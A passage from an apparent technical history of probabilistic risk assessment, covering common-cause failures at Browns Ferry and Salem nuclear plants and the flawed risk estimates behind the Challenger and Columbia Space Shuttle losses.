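| Shared cause disables both pumps | 1 | 0.001 | 92% |
| Pumps fail independently | 2 | 0.000081 | 7% |
| Control power fails | 1 | 0.00001 | 1% |
| All cut sets | | 0.00109 | |

Buying a third identical pump helps very little if the shared cause disables all three. The probability of losing them all falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. If the pumps failed independently, the third would cut that probability a hundredfold, to one in a million. A pump of a different design in another room would probably be a better purchase, since fewer causes could disable it along with the others.

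The shared cause outweighs independent failures when β is larger than *p*. A β of 1% doubles the estimate for pumps that fail once in a hundred demands, and a β of 0.01% doubles it for parts that fail once in ten thousand. The independence assumption therefore produces the largest relative error for very reliable equipment, which also has the fewest recorded failures from which to estimate β.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) defines a common-cause failure as a dependent failure whose cause does not appear in the model as a basic event. The loss of control power does not qualify, because the tree already includes it. To account for the remaining shared causes, analysts choose groups of components they think are vulnerable, add a common-cause event for each group, and estimate its probability from past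 events in which several components failed.

### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, two of the three boiling-water reactors at Browns Ferry were running at full power, and the third was still under construction. Workers had opened a sealed hole in a wall to add cables and were resealing it. The hole connected the cable spreading room, directly below the two reactors' shared control room, to the building that housed the Unit 1 reactor. The ventilation system kept the pressure slightly higher in the spreading room, so air would flow through any gap in the seal. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, a bulletin sent out soon afterwards, the workers were using a candle flame to check a temporary seal for leaks. The seal was polyurethane foam, and it caught fire.

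The fire spread along the cables into the reactor building. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, reports that it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, by the campaign group NIRS, reports that the fire burned for seven and a half hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables. Design rules required the cables of redundant systems to run apart, so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable them all. Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had violated those rules, and the systems were less separate in the building than on the drawings.

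Both reactors shut down, but their fuel still produced decay heat, and the fire had disabled Unit 1's normal means of removing it. A control rod drive pump still worked and could force some water into the reactor at high pressure, but too little to keep the fuel covered in the first hours. Seven of the eleven relief valves had failed early in the fire. The operators used the other four to lower the pressure below 350 pounds per square inch, so that a condensate pump from the plant's ordinary steam circuit could add more water.

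After about five and a half hours, staff also lost control of those four valves. The control rod drive pump was then the only source of water, and Lewis and colleagues judged its capacity inadequate for the long term. Staff restored control of the valves in 3 hours and 50 minutes, and the core survived. The loss of the valves was itself a common-cause failure, because all four drew compressed air from one tank, which frequent use had emptied.

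The Commission appointed a special group to draw lessons from the fire, and these were published in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976). New fire protection regulations followed.

### How the Reactor Safety Study counted the fire

The Browns Ferry fire happened between the draft of the Reactor Safety Study, released in August 1974, and the final version of October 1975. The Environmental Protection Agency pointed out that a single cause had just disabled several systems at two reactors. In response, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), Appendix XI of the final study, says that the study's analysts had considered large electrical fires earlier, but only qualitatively. They had thought that a fire near the cable spreading room was unlikely to start, that firefighting would limit it,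 and that cable separation would probably prevent a large release of radioactivity.

The analysts calculated the probability that the fire would have melted Unit 1's core. The dangerous period was when the relief valves weren't working. The analysts assumed the water would take about two hours to fall too low, and estimated how likely each possible way of preventing this was to fail in that time.

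| Possible rescue | Assumed repair time | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run a steam-driven pump on steam from the auxiliary boiler | median 1.5 hours | 0.4 |
| Open a bypass to double the flow from the control rod drive pump | median 1 hour | 0.3 |
| Restore the standby liquid control pumps | mean 2.5 hours | 0.4 |
| Keep or regain control of the relief valves | mean 3.8 hours for the failed controls | 0.06 |

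Multiplying the four gives about 0.003, or a 1 in 300 chance of a core melt once the fire had started. The industry had experienced one such fire in about 200 reactor-years, so the frequency of core melts from such fires was about 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, or 20% of the study's total from all other causes. The analysts concluded that the fire did not affect the validity of the overall assessment, because a 20% increase was well within its stated uncertainty.

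That is a reasonable defence of the total but not of the ranking. The largest sequence on the study's list for Surry had a frequency of about 9 in a million, so the fire, at 10 in a million, would have ranked first. The comparison is loose because Surry is a different type of reactor, but a sequence of this size clearly belonged among the dominant ones, and the draft had assigned it no number.

The 20% is also sensitive to the assumed repair times. When the analysts made most of them 50% longer, the core-melt frequency rose to 5 in 100,000, which equals the total from all other causes. Shorter times lowered it to 2 in a million. The analysts also treated the repairs as independent because the plant had enough people to work on several at once, but those people would have been working in the same damaged plant during the same emergency. Elsewhere in the study, they tested for common causes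 by replacing the combined probability of a group of failures with the smallest single probability in the group. As an extreme case, applying that test to the three ways of adding water replaces 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 with 0.3 and raises the core-melt frequency to about 9 in 100,000, nearly twice the total from all other causes.

Lewis and colleagues had a different objection to the calculation. It treated the failure of the last four relief valves as a random event, but the valves stopped when their air ran out, and the timing depended on how often the operators used them. The analysts had assumed an average time to failure of 5.5 hours because that was when the valves failed. This gave a 63% chance of an earlier failure, when the fuel was hotter and the danger greater. By the same reasoning, the committee wrote, a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of going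 500 on the next. The committee declined to say whether 1 in 300 was better or worse than other people's figures.

The objection is sound, and it makes the number hard to interpret. Knowing about the air tank could lower the estimate if the operators were certain to have several hours of air, or raise it if heavier use would have emptied the tank sooner. The analysts acknowledged that their result applied to one particular fire, and they recommended collecting data on fires and building a proper model of them.

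### The recovery that the model lacked

Browns Ferry also exposed an omission that would overstate risk. If an analyst in 1974 had thought of the fire but credited only the emergency cooling systems, the event tree would have led to a core melt every time, because all of those systems were disabled at Unit 1. At one fire in 200 reactor-years, the core-melt frequency from fires alone would have been a hundred times the study's total for all other causes. Crediting the condensate pump, the control rod drive pump and the repair crews lowers the probability of a core melt after such a fire from certainty to 1 in 300.

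Analysts left such measures out partly because they can check whether an emergency pump has power and water, but can hardly list everything an inventive crew might connect to a reactor. Some measures would also break the rules. When General Electric asked why the study gave no credit for preventing the containment from bursting under pressure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that venting the containment would violate existing procedures and that the plant's vents were probably too small.

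Lewis and colleagues had this rescue in mind when they faulted the study for giving operators too little credit. They also noted that people had started the fire and made mistakes in fighting it, such as not using water early on.

There is no reason to expect missing recoveries to cancel out missing failures, since they occur in different accidents and can differ greatly in size. The total might be about right by luck, but the ranking could still be wrong. Recovery can also fail from a shared cause, as happened when the relief valves ran out of air.

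### The case that common causes were under control

Many reviewers of the draft doubted that fault trees could handle common-cause failures, which the study called common-mode failures. The study argued that the problem was much smaller than it looked. The event trees for Surry allowed about 130,000 accident sequences, with millions of possible links between systems. Removing the physically meaningless sequences left about 650, and removing those with negligible probability compared with others that had similar releases left 78. In 51 of these, at most one safety system failed, so a common cause could not link failures in two systems. The other 27 involved only six combinations of two systems.

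Within each system, the fault trees went down to relays, wires and gaskets. They included human errors that could disable several parts together, such as miscalibrating a set of sensors. As a last check for common causes, the analysts treated suspicious combinations of failures as single failures and recalculated. The results hardly changed, because single failures, human error and maintenance already made most systems fairly unreliable in the calculations.

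Lewis and colleagues objected that the study followed up only the sequences that ordinary analysis had found reasonably likely, and that a common cause could bring about a sequence this filter had removed. The study's analysts had partly guarded against that. They discarded a sequence only if it was still about a hundred times less likely than the dominant sequences when its double and triple failures were treated as single ones.

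This precaution works if one system's failure causes another to fail. It works much less well for an event that starts the accident and also disables the safeguards, because several systems may then be almost certain to fail. The analysts searched for such events separately, considering fragments from a broken flywheel, exploding gas bottles and vehicle crashes, and found nothing significant. Their search covered only the causes they had listed, and they had dismissed the cable fire without a calculation.

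The committee recommended concentrating on the initiating events. It named eight kinds, including fires, earthquakes, floods, explosions and human error, and argued that a plant with adequate defences against each would have little need for philosophical debate about common causes. This approach suits hazards such as flammable seals, but it helps less with a fault that develops undetected inside two identical machines.

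### The breakers at Salem

Salem's Unit 1 was a pressurized-water reactor with two trip breakers in series. They carried the current that held the control rods above the core, so opening either breaker would drop the rods and stop the chain reaction. On 25 February 1983, while the reactor was starting up, the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system correctly signalled both breakers to open, but neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later.

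Investigators then discovered that the automatic shutdown had also failed three days earlier, on 22 February. Nobody had noticed because an operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage.

Each breaker had an undervoltage device meant to release a latch when the automatic signal cut off its current, but the devices had stuck in both breakers. Investigators linked the sticking to wear, dirt and poor lubrication, and the plant had not followed the manufacturer's maintenance advice. The manual switch worked because it also energized a shunt coil, a second device that opened the breakers in a different way. The Commission later required plants with this design to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. A third breaker of the same kind, maintained the same way, might have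 helped very little.

The Reactor Safety Study had estimated the probability that automatic shutdown fails at about 1 in 10,000 per demand. Two failures in a row would have a probability of 1 in 100 million if they were independent, but these were not, because nobody had repaired the breakers after the first failure.

The one faulty pair of breakers at Salem is compatible with the study's figure as an average. At about ten demands per reactor-year, the figure implies one failure in 1,000 reactor-years, and American power reactors had run for somewhat less than that by 1983. But the average was far too low for Salem that week, and the plant's staff could not have known this from the figure.

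Experience could not have confirmed the figure in 1975 either. The record available to the study covered roughly 2,000 demands, which supported an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability was below 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 demands without a failure. Failures would also have had to be recorded correctly, and the one on 22 February would probably have been recorded as a successful shutdown if the second event had not occurred.

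### The common-cause share in later assessments

Later PRAs routinely included common-cause events. In Generic Issue 145, a review of ways to reduce common-cause failures, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission measured how much these failures contributed to core damage frequency at five plants. Four of the plant assessments came from NUREG-1150, the Commission's 1990 study of severe accident risks, and the fifth was a separate PRA of the LaSalle plant in Illinois. The staff set the common-cause terms in the dominant cut sets to zero and recalculated the core damage frequency.

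| Plant | Core damage frequency per reactor-year | With common-cause terms at zero | Common-cause share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 0.000032 | 0.000021 | 33.6% |
| Sequoyah | 0.000053 | 0.000042 | 19.9% |
| Peach Bottom | 0.0000036 | 0.0000032 | 11.6% |
| Grand Gulf | 0.0000021 | 0.0000012 | 41.2% |
| LaSalle | 0.000032 | 0.000013 | 59.4% |

On average, common causes accounted for about a third of the calculated risk. At LaSalle, an analyst who assumed that failures were independent would have missed more than half of the calculated risk. These shares are large enough to justify the reviewers' concern in 1975, but the later plants and methods differed too much from those in the older study for the percentages to be used to correct it.

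The table covers only the common causes that analysts had modelled, and the Commission's staff noted that the PRAs did not include every common cause or every system. A low share, like Peach Bottom's, could mean that the plant's equipment is well separated or that the analysts modelled fewer shared causes. The four NUREG-1150 results also cover only internal events, which by the usual convention of nuclear PRA exclude fires, so they would not include a repeat of the Browns Ferry fire.

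Generic Issue 145 led to a database of common-cause events at American plants from 1980 to 1995, but to no new requirements. Unlike a list of imagined causes, a beta factor estimated from such data includes causes that the analyst would never have thought of, provided that they have already disabled similar equipment somewhere. An analyst can therefore estimate the probability that two breakers will both stick without foreseeing that dried lubricant could be the cause.

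The database cannot do the same for a cause that has not yet occurred, or for one that affects unlike systems. Records of pumps failing together are of little use in assessing a fire that disables pumps, valves and instruments by damaging their cables. Nor does the database help with parts that the PRA leaves out. The Commission's staff found widespread problems with solenoid valves, many of them in components that no PRA modelled.

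Tests can also miss a shared weakness. A motor-operated valve may open easily in a test but stick against the high pressure of a real accident, and an identical valve may do the same. One proposal in Generic Issue 145 was to track the dates of failures, since a cluster can reveal a shared cause before anyone has identified it. Another was to review past faults in a few very reliable components, including the breakers that shut down the reactor, and check whether each fault could also affect the others.

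## O-rings, foam and the Space Shuttle's risk estimates

At Salem, poor lubrication disabled two breakers, either of which could have shut down the reactor. Each joint in the Space Shuttle's boosters also depended on two similar parts, rubber seals called O-rings, and cold weather impaired both. On 28 January 1986 hot gas leaked through one of these joints, and the Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA's engineers had written years earlier that such a failure could kill the crew, but the agency's risk figures did not reflect it.

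A Shuttle consisted of an orbiter (a winged spacecraft with three main engines), a large external tank of liquid fuel covered in insulating foam, and two solid rocket boosters. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam from the tank punctured its left wing during launch, and the orbiter broke up while returning to Earth. By then NASA had several PRAs of the Shuttle, and a separate study had analysed damage from falling foam.

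### A list of dangers without probabilities

NASA had no full PRA of the Shuttle before the Challenger accident. It relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis, which the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes. Engineers worked out the worst result of each way a part could fail. A part whose failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew went on a critical items list as Criticality 1, or as Criticality 1R if it had a backup. NASA policy forbade flying with such parts, so engineers wrote a justification for keeping each one, and managers then waived the rule.

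A Criticality 1 failure is a minimal cut set of order one, since nothing else has to go wrong. A 1R part belongs to a cut set of at least two failures. NASA therefore had a long list of cut sets but no probabilities to rank them. The booster joint was on the list before the accident. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that the list had 2,369 items before the accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it.

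The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, a chapter of the same 1988 report, found that NASA did not formally estimate the chances of these failures. The written justifications usually contained information that could have helped with an estimate, but engineers seemed to use it only to argue for waivers.

The criticality labels were a poor way to rank parts by risk. The National Research Council's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the report, gives a hypothetical example. One part has no backup and fails once in a thousand missions. One in a hundred of those failures destroys the vehicle, so the part causes a loss once in 100,000 missions. Another part has a backup but fails once in a hundred missions. The backup then fails about 6% of the time, which almost always destroys the vehicle, so this part causes a loss about once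 in 1,700 missions. The part with the backup is 60 times as dangerous, although its 1R label makes it look safer.

NASA had distrusted such calculations since its discouraging early estimate for Apollo. Paté-Cornell and Dillon blame that result on analysts who deliberately chose a pessimistic failure rate for every subsystem. Combining the rates compounded the pessimism, and the absurd total discredited the method. A few years later, NASA staff were casually quoting failure probabilities of one in 100,000 or one in a million per flight, with little to support them.

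### A joint that opened under pressure

Each booster was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel. Workers connected the cylinders at the launch site, at six "field joints" per Shuttle. The rim of one cylinder fitted into a U-shaped groove on the next. Two O-rings ran around the joint to hold in the burning gas, and putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure was meant to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the metal surfaces and seal it. If the primary ring leaked, the secondary ring was meant to do the same.

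The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the joint problem back to a 1977 test. Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, expected the joint to tighten under pressure. When its engineers pressurized a case with water to one and a half times the motor's operating pressure, the metal surfaces instead bent apart, an effect engineers called joint rotation. The gas could still hold the primary ring in the widening gap, but nothing pressed on the secondary ring, which could lose contact with the metal and be out of position when needed.

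Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign that October. He also drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign. In the first he warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", and in the second he called Thiokol's view of the joint completely unacceptable. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol kept the joint design.

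NASA put the joint on its critical items list in November 1980 as Criticality 1R, the classification for redundant parts. But according to the same entry, nobody could verify the secondary seal once the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall changed the classification to Criticality 1 in December 1982, which officially made the joint a single point of failure. The new entry listed loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the result of a leak. NASA headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

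The justification for keeping the joint cited the Titan III, an Air Force rocket that had flown successfully with one O-ring per joint. But the insulation of neighbouring segments fitted tightly together in the Titan's joints, and the rocket's designers did not intend the O-ring to take the main force of the gas. The Titan's record was therefore weak evidence of how a Shuttle O-ring would perform, since the Shuttle's O-ring had to take that force.

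Reclassifying the joint should have greatly raised any estimate of its risk. If each ring failed independently once in a thousand times, losing the backup would make a leak a thousand times more likely. But NASA had no calculation to update, and its managers kept relying on the second ring. Several told the commission that the second ring would lose contact only in the worst case, when small errors in the dimensions of the parts added up. At a headquarters review in February 1985, more than two years after the reclassification, redundancy was still one of the reasons for accepting damage to the O-rings.

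By January 1986 NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 flights, which had 138 field joints in total. The commission's table of damage shows that hot gas had passed the primary ring in four of those joints. If the secondary ring offered no protection, a booster failure probability of 1 in 100,000 was far too low. If it did offer protection, engineers needed to know how often it would work and under what conditions.

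### How cold affected both seals

In 1982 and 1983 engineers judged the secondary ring by the shape and movement of the metal parts, without considering the temperature of the rubber. In January 1985 NASA launched flight 51-C with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Hot gas passed the primary rings in two field joints, and in one of them the heat reached the secondary ring for the first time.

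Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the rate the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

In a real joint, the secondary ring had much less time to seal than the 2.4 seconds measured in the bench test. Thiokol told Marshall in August 1985 that the ring would seal if needed within 0.17 seconds of ignition, but had only a slight chance after 0.33 seconds. The bench test did not reproduce every condition in a motor, but a delay of 2.4 seconds made the secondary ring a doubtful backup even on a mild day. Cold made the secondary ring less reliable and also slowed the primary ring, which gave the gas more time to blow past. The two failures were therefore likely to occur on the same launch,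 as in the common-cause failures at Browns Ferry and Salem.

Cold may also have impaired the joint by freezing water inside it. A U.S. House committee, which also investigated the accident, concluded that either stiff rubber in a rotating joint or ice had unseated Challenger's secondary O-ring. Seven inches of rain had fallen while the Shuttle stood on the launch pad, and workers had found water in the joints of an earlier flight's boosters.

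Another warning came in April 1985, on a flight with O-rings at 75°F. In one of the joints between a booster and its nozzle, the primary ring never sealed. Hot gas burned away 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice the maximum of 0.090 inches that engineers had calculated. The secondary ring was damaged but held. Marshall imposed a formal launch constraint and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, success or failure would be a "jump ball".

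### Estimates before Challenger

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's figure, he observed, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

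A chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) includes two other early analyses, under the names Wiggins and Weatherwax. Feynman also reports figures from a range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground from failed rockets.

| Source of estimate | Chance of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
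| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 per flight | opinion, without a formal analysis |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per flight | probably assumed booster figures in place of the rocket record |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 per flight | engineering judgment |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 per flight | probably the record of earlier rockets |
| Range safety officer | about 1 in 50 for each mature solid rocket | 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, with an allowance for early design errors |

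The figures do not all cover the same risk. The range safety officer's figure is for one rocket, so it must be doubled for the Shuttle's two. Some accounts give management's 1 in 100,000 as the chance of losing the vehicle, and others give it as the chance of a booster failure alone. A NASA official told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. But differences in what the figures cover cannot explain a gap of a thousandfold or more.

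In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones describes how one of the low estimates came about. NASA needed a risk study because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered space probe. The first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and assumed 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment". According to an Air Force review, the new numbers had no quantitative justification and the boosters' failure rate was around 1 in 100. Jones does not name the first study's analysts, but the assumed range matches the one that Benjamin and colleagues attribute to Wiggins. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 is close to what the rocket record implies for two boosters.

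NASA argued that the record came from rockets without crews and that crewed flights received more care. That is a reasonable argument for a somewhat lower failure rate. Feynman accepted that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the rate for one solid rocket below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA had no evidence that extra care had made its boosters hundreds of times safer than other rockets.

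Estimates of the chance of main engine failure varied just as widely. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall at 1 in 300, and those engineers' managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own estimate of the risk from undiscovered engine faults. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, so the chance was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's category for "other" scenarios, but Feynman could base his estimate on a record of earlier surprises.

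The Shuttle's 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost on the 25th were too few to settle the argument. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 35 per flight, the chance of completing all 24 without a loss would have been 50%. The damaged O-rings were much better evidence. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, which showed that the near misses before the accident could have revealed a much higher failure probability.

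### The flights left off the plot

On the evening before the launch, engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy Space Center held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F. *Challenger*, a teaching note by Cherry from the University of Waterloo, reproduces a plot of the data they discussed. It shows the number of damage incidents against joint temperature for the seven flights on which field-joint O-rings had suffered heat damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had the most incidents, but a flight at 75°F had two. The points formed a rough U, and the participants concluded that the record showed no effect of temperature.

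Some Thiokol engineers wanted to delay Challenger's launch until the temperature was at least 53°F, and Roger Boisjoly argued from the physical evidence that cold affected the seals. In its final recommendation, Thiokol supported launching and called the temperature data inconclusive for predicting whether gas would blow past the primary O-ring.

The plot left out the flights without damage because the people who prepared it thought those flights had nothing to say about temperature. Yet the question was how often damage occurred at each temperature, and nobody can calculate that without counting the undamaged flights. The commission's table gives both kinds:

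| Temperature of the joint | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights without | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

The engineers saw only the first column of numbers, in which damage looks about as common in warm weather as in cold. (The table omits one warm flight, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses a temperature cutoff chosen after looking at the data.

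The U shape also depended on so few points that a single incident may have hidden the trend. Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly if the flight at 75°F had damaged one O-ring instead of two.

The pressure used to test the seals could also have contributed to the damage, but cold still mattered when the pressure was the same. Before each flight, workers tested the seals by forcing air between the O-rings, and in 1984 NASA raised the pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. All four cold flights came after this change, so pressure might have explained their damage. But among the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the 11 warmer ones did.

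### What a risk calculation would have given

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) is the fullest reanalysis. It used all 23 flights for which NASA had recovered the boosters, and related the probability of O-ring damage to temperature with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. One version counted how many of the six primary O-rings were damaged on each flight, and another recorded only whether a flight had any damage. The paper found strong evidence of a temperature effect and estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint at 31°F. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut this to about 2%, which was still 2,000 times management's figure.

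The National Research Council's appendix sets out a similar calculation step by step. Hoadley served on the committee that produced it, so it is not an independent check on the 1989 paper. Its model for the erosion of a primary O-ring is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma s$$

where *p* is the probability of erosion in one joint, *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and *s* is the leak-test pressure. The committee estimated β, the effect of temperature, at −0.17, with a 90% interval from −0.28 to −0.06. The negative sign means that erosion becomes less likely as the temperature rises. The interval for pressure included zero, so the data gave no clear sign that pressure mattered once the model took account of temperature.

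At 31°F and the higher test pressure, the model gives each primary ring a 95% chance of erosion. Gas had blown past about 29% of eroded primary rings on earlier flights, counting both field and nozzle joints. When that happened, the secondary ring suffered erosion in two cases out of seven. If *q* is the chance that an eroded secondary ring then fails, the chance of losing one joint is

$$0.95 \times 0.292 \times 0.286 \times q \approx 0.079\,q$$

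and the chance of losing at least one of the six is

$$1 - (1 - 0.079\,q)^6$$

No secondary ring had failed before Challenger, so the flight record could not provide an estimate of *q*. The chance of losing a joint on the flight is about 11% if an eroded secondary ring fails one time in four, about 22% if it fails half the time, as Boisjoly's "jump ball" suggests, and 39% if it always fails. This formula gives about 13%, the figure in the 1989 paper, when *q* is 0.3.

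The uncertainty is large because the launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight, so the model had to extend the trend well beyond the data. The 90% interval for erosion at 31°F runs from 50% to nearly 100%. With *q* fixed at one in four, the interval for losing a joint runs from about 1% to 12%, and it would be wider if *q* were also treated as uncertain. Dalal and his colleagues also gave a distribution of possible failure probabilities, with a median of at least 13% and a mean of at least 16%. Even 1% is a thousand times management's estimate, so the argument against launching did not depend on a precise estimate.

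Hindsight helped these analysts because they knew which of more than two thousand critical items had failed. The National Research Council's committee modelled only that one scenario, whereas an analyst in 1985 would also have had to cover the engines, the tank and the rest of the Shuttle. Jones argues that the accident inquiries made the causes look more obvious than they had been.

Cold was already a suspected cause of seal problems before the launch. Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that it increased the chance of gas getting past the seals, and temperature was the subject of the teleconference. All the flight data also existed by then, but the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis that would have connected cold with damage. From that analysis, managers would have learned that the risk was thousands of times greater than they believed and that waiting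 for warmer weather could remove most of it. They could not have predicted the accident from it, since at a 13% risk the launch would still probably succeed.

### The risk assessments of the 1990s

After Challenger, NASA gradually accepted PRA. Two trial studies, one of the auxiliary power units and one of a system that pressurized the main propulsion tanks, found important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier methods had missed. They also found that items below Criticality 1 could contribute as much as 30% of the risk, so an analysis limited to single points of failure would underestimate the total. A larger study followed before the launch of Galileo. It gave a median estimate of 1 in 78 for the loss of a Shuttle but covered only the ascent, because it was meant to find out whether an accident would release plutonium.

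Fragola and Frank (1995) made the first attempt at a PRA of a whole mission in *Probabilistic risk assessment of the space shuttle*. Their employer, the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, prepared it for NASA. The assessment uses a fault tree to divide the risk of losing the vehicle among its subsystems. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give the result as between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230 per flight.

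A single figure of 1 in 131 almost certainly comes from this study, since 131 is very close to the geometric mean of 76 and 230. Benjamin and colleagues label it "1985" in a chart that compares it with NASA's later recalculation of the risk of early flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression*. That date is probably a misprint, because library records date the study to 1995. If it were correct, NASA would have had a realistic PRA before the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times gives 1 in 248 for the contractor's update, a figure that may cover only the ascent, as 1 in 78 did.

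Another PRA, in 1998, gave 1 in 234, though Benjamin and colleagues describe its scope as limited. To save money, the analysts in the 1995 study left out components that they assumed added negligible risk. They also left out some external causes, such as tiny meteoroids penetrating systems other than the heat-shield tiles. This suggests that they did count penetration of the tiles.

### What the tile study found

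The most detailed analysis of heat-shield damage was a separate project. Stanford News reports that after Challenger, NASA agreed to let Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, study some part of the Shuttle. She avoided the O-rings because she expected NASA to work on them intensively, and she wanted to "get the next one". In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* she recalls that the head of NASA's mission safety office and some astronauts were worried about the tiles that protected the orbiter from re-entry heat. She and her student Paul Fischbeck sent NASA their report in December 1990.

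They divided the surface of the orbiter into zones and followed an accident through four steps, which *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* describes. First a tile comes off, because debris hits it or because its bond is weak. The loss may then spread to neighbouring tiles. Heat may burn through the exposed skin, depending on the size of the gap, and finally the burn-through may disable a critical system underneath. For a gap of a given size, the risk in a zone is roughly the product

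$$P(\text{tile lost}) \times P(\text{gap grows}) \times P(\text{burn-through}) \times P(\text{critical system fails})$$

A tile could be dangerous because debris often hit it, because the heat there was intense, or because it covered something vital. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the black tiles on the underside accounted for about 10% of the total risk of losing a Shuttle. About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of that risk, so inspectors could concentrate on a small part of the surface.

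The study also identified the source of the debris. The Shuttle had lost only two tiles in flight by then, and neither loss had damaged the orbiter's skin. One tile had a weak bond. Debris had knocked off the other, and a chemical analysis of the gap it left suggested that the debris was insulation from the external tank. Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy Space Center looked after the tiles, so Marshall could reduce the risk to Kennedy's tiles by improving the foam.

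NASA acted on part of this. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), managers at Kennedy ran special tests on zones of tiles after they received the report. *Thermal protection system of the Space Shuttle's orbiter*, written by a NASA team, also warned of a general lack of awareness that debris could damage the tiles, and recommended showing employees photographs and samples of the debris.

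### Foam on the leading edge

The foam that destroyed Columbia punctured the front edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. That edge was protected by reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite, rather than tiles. Some accounts, including Jones's, say the foam damaged tiles, which makes the accident sound closer to what the 1990 study analyzed than it was.

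The study identified the right source of debris and much of the right sequence, in which foam came off the tank, damaged the heat shield and let in heat that put the vehicle at risk. But its probabilities were for damage to tiles, which could come loose and leave a gap that might spread, and did not apply to a hole in a rigid wing panel. Including the panels would have required separate estimates of how often foam hit them, how hard a hit would break them, and whether the orbiter could survive re-entry with a hole of a given size.

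Foam also looked less dangerous than it was because orbiters had returned safely from earlier flights on which debris damaged their tiles. As with the O-rings, managers could treat each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable. Jones writes that the Columbia investigators also compared NASA's acceptance of foam strikes to its acceptance of O-ring erosion.

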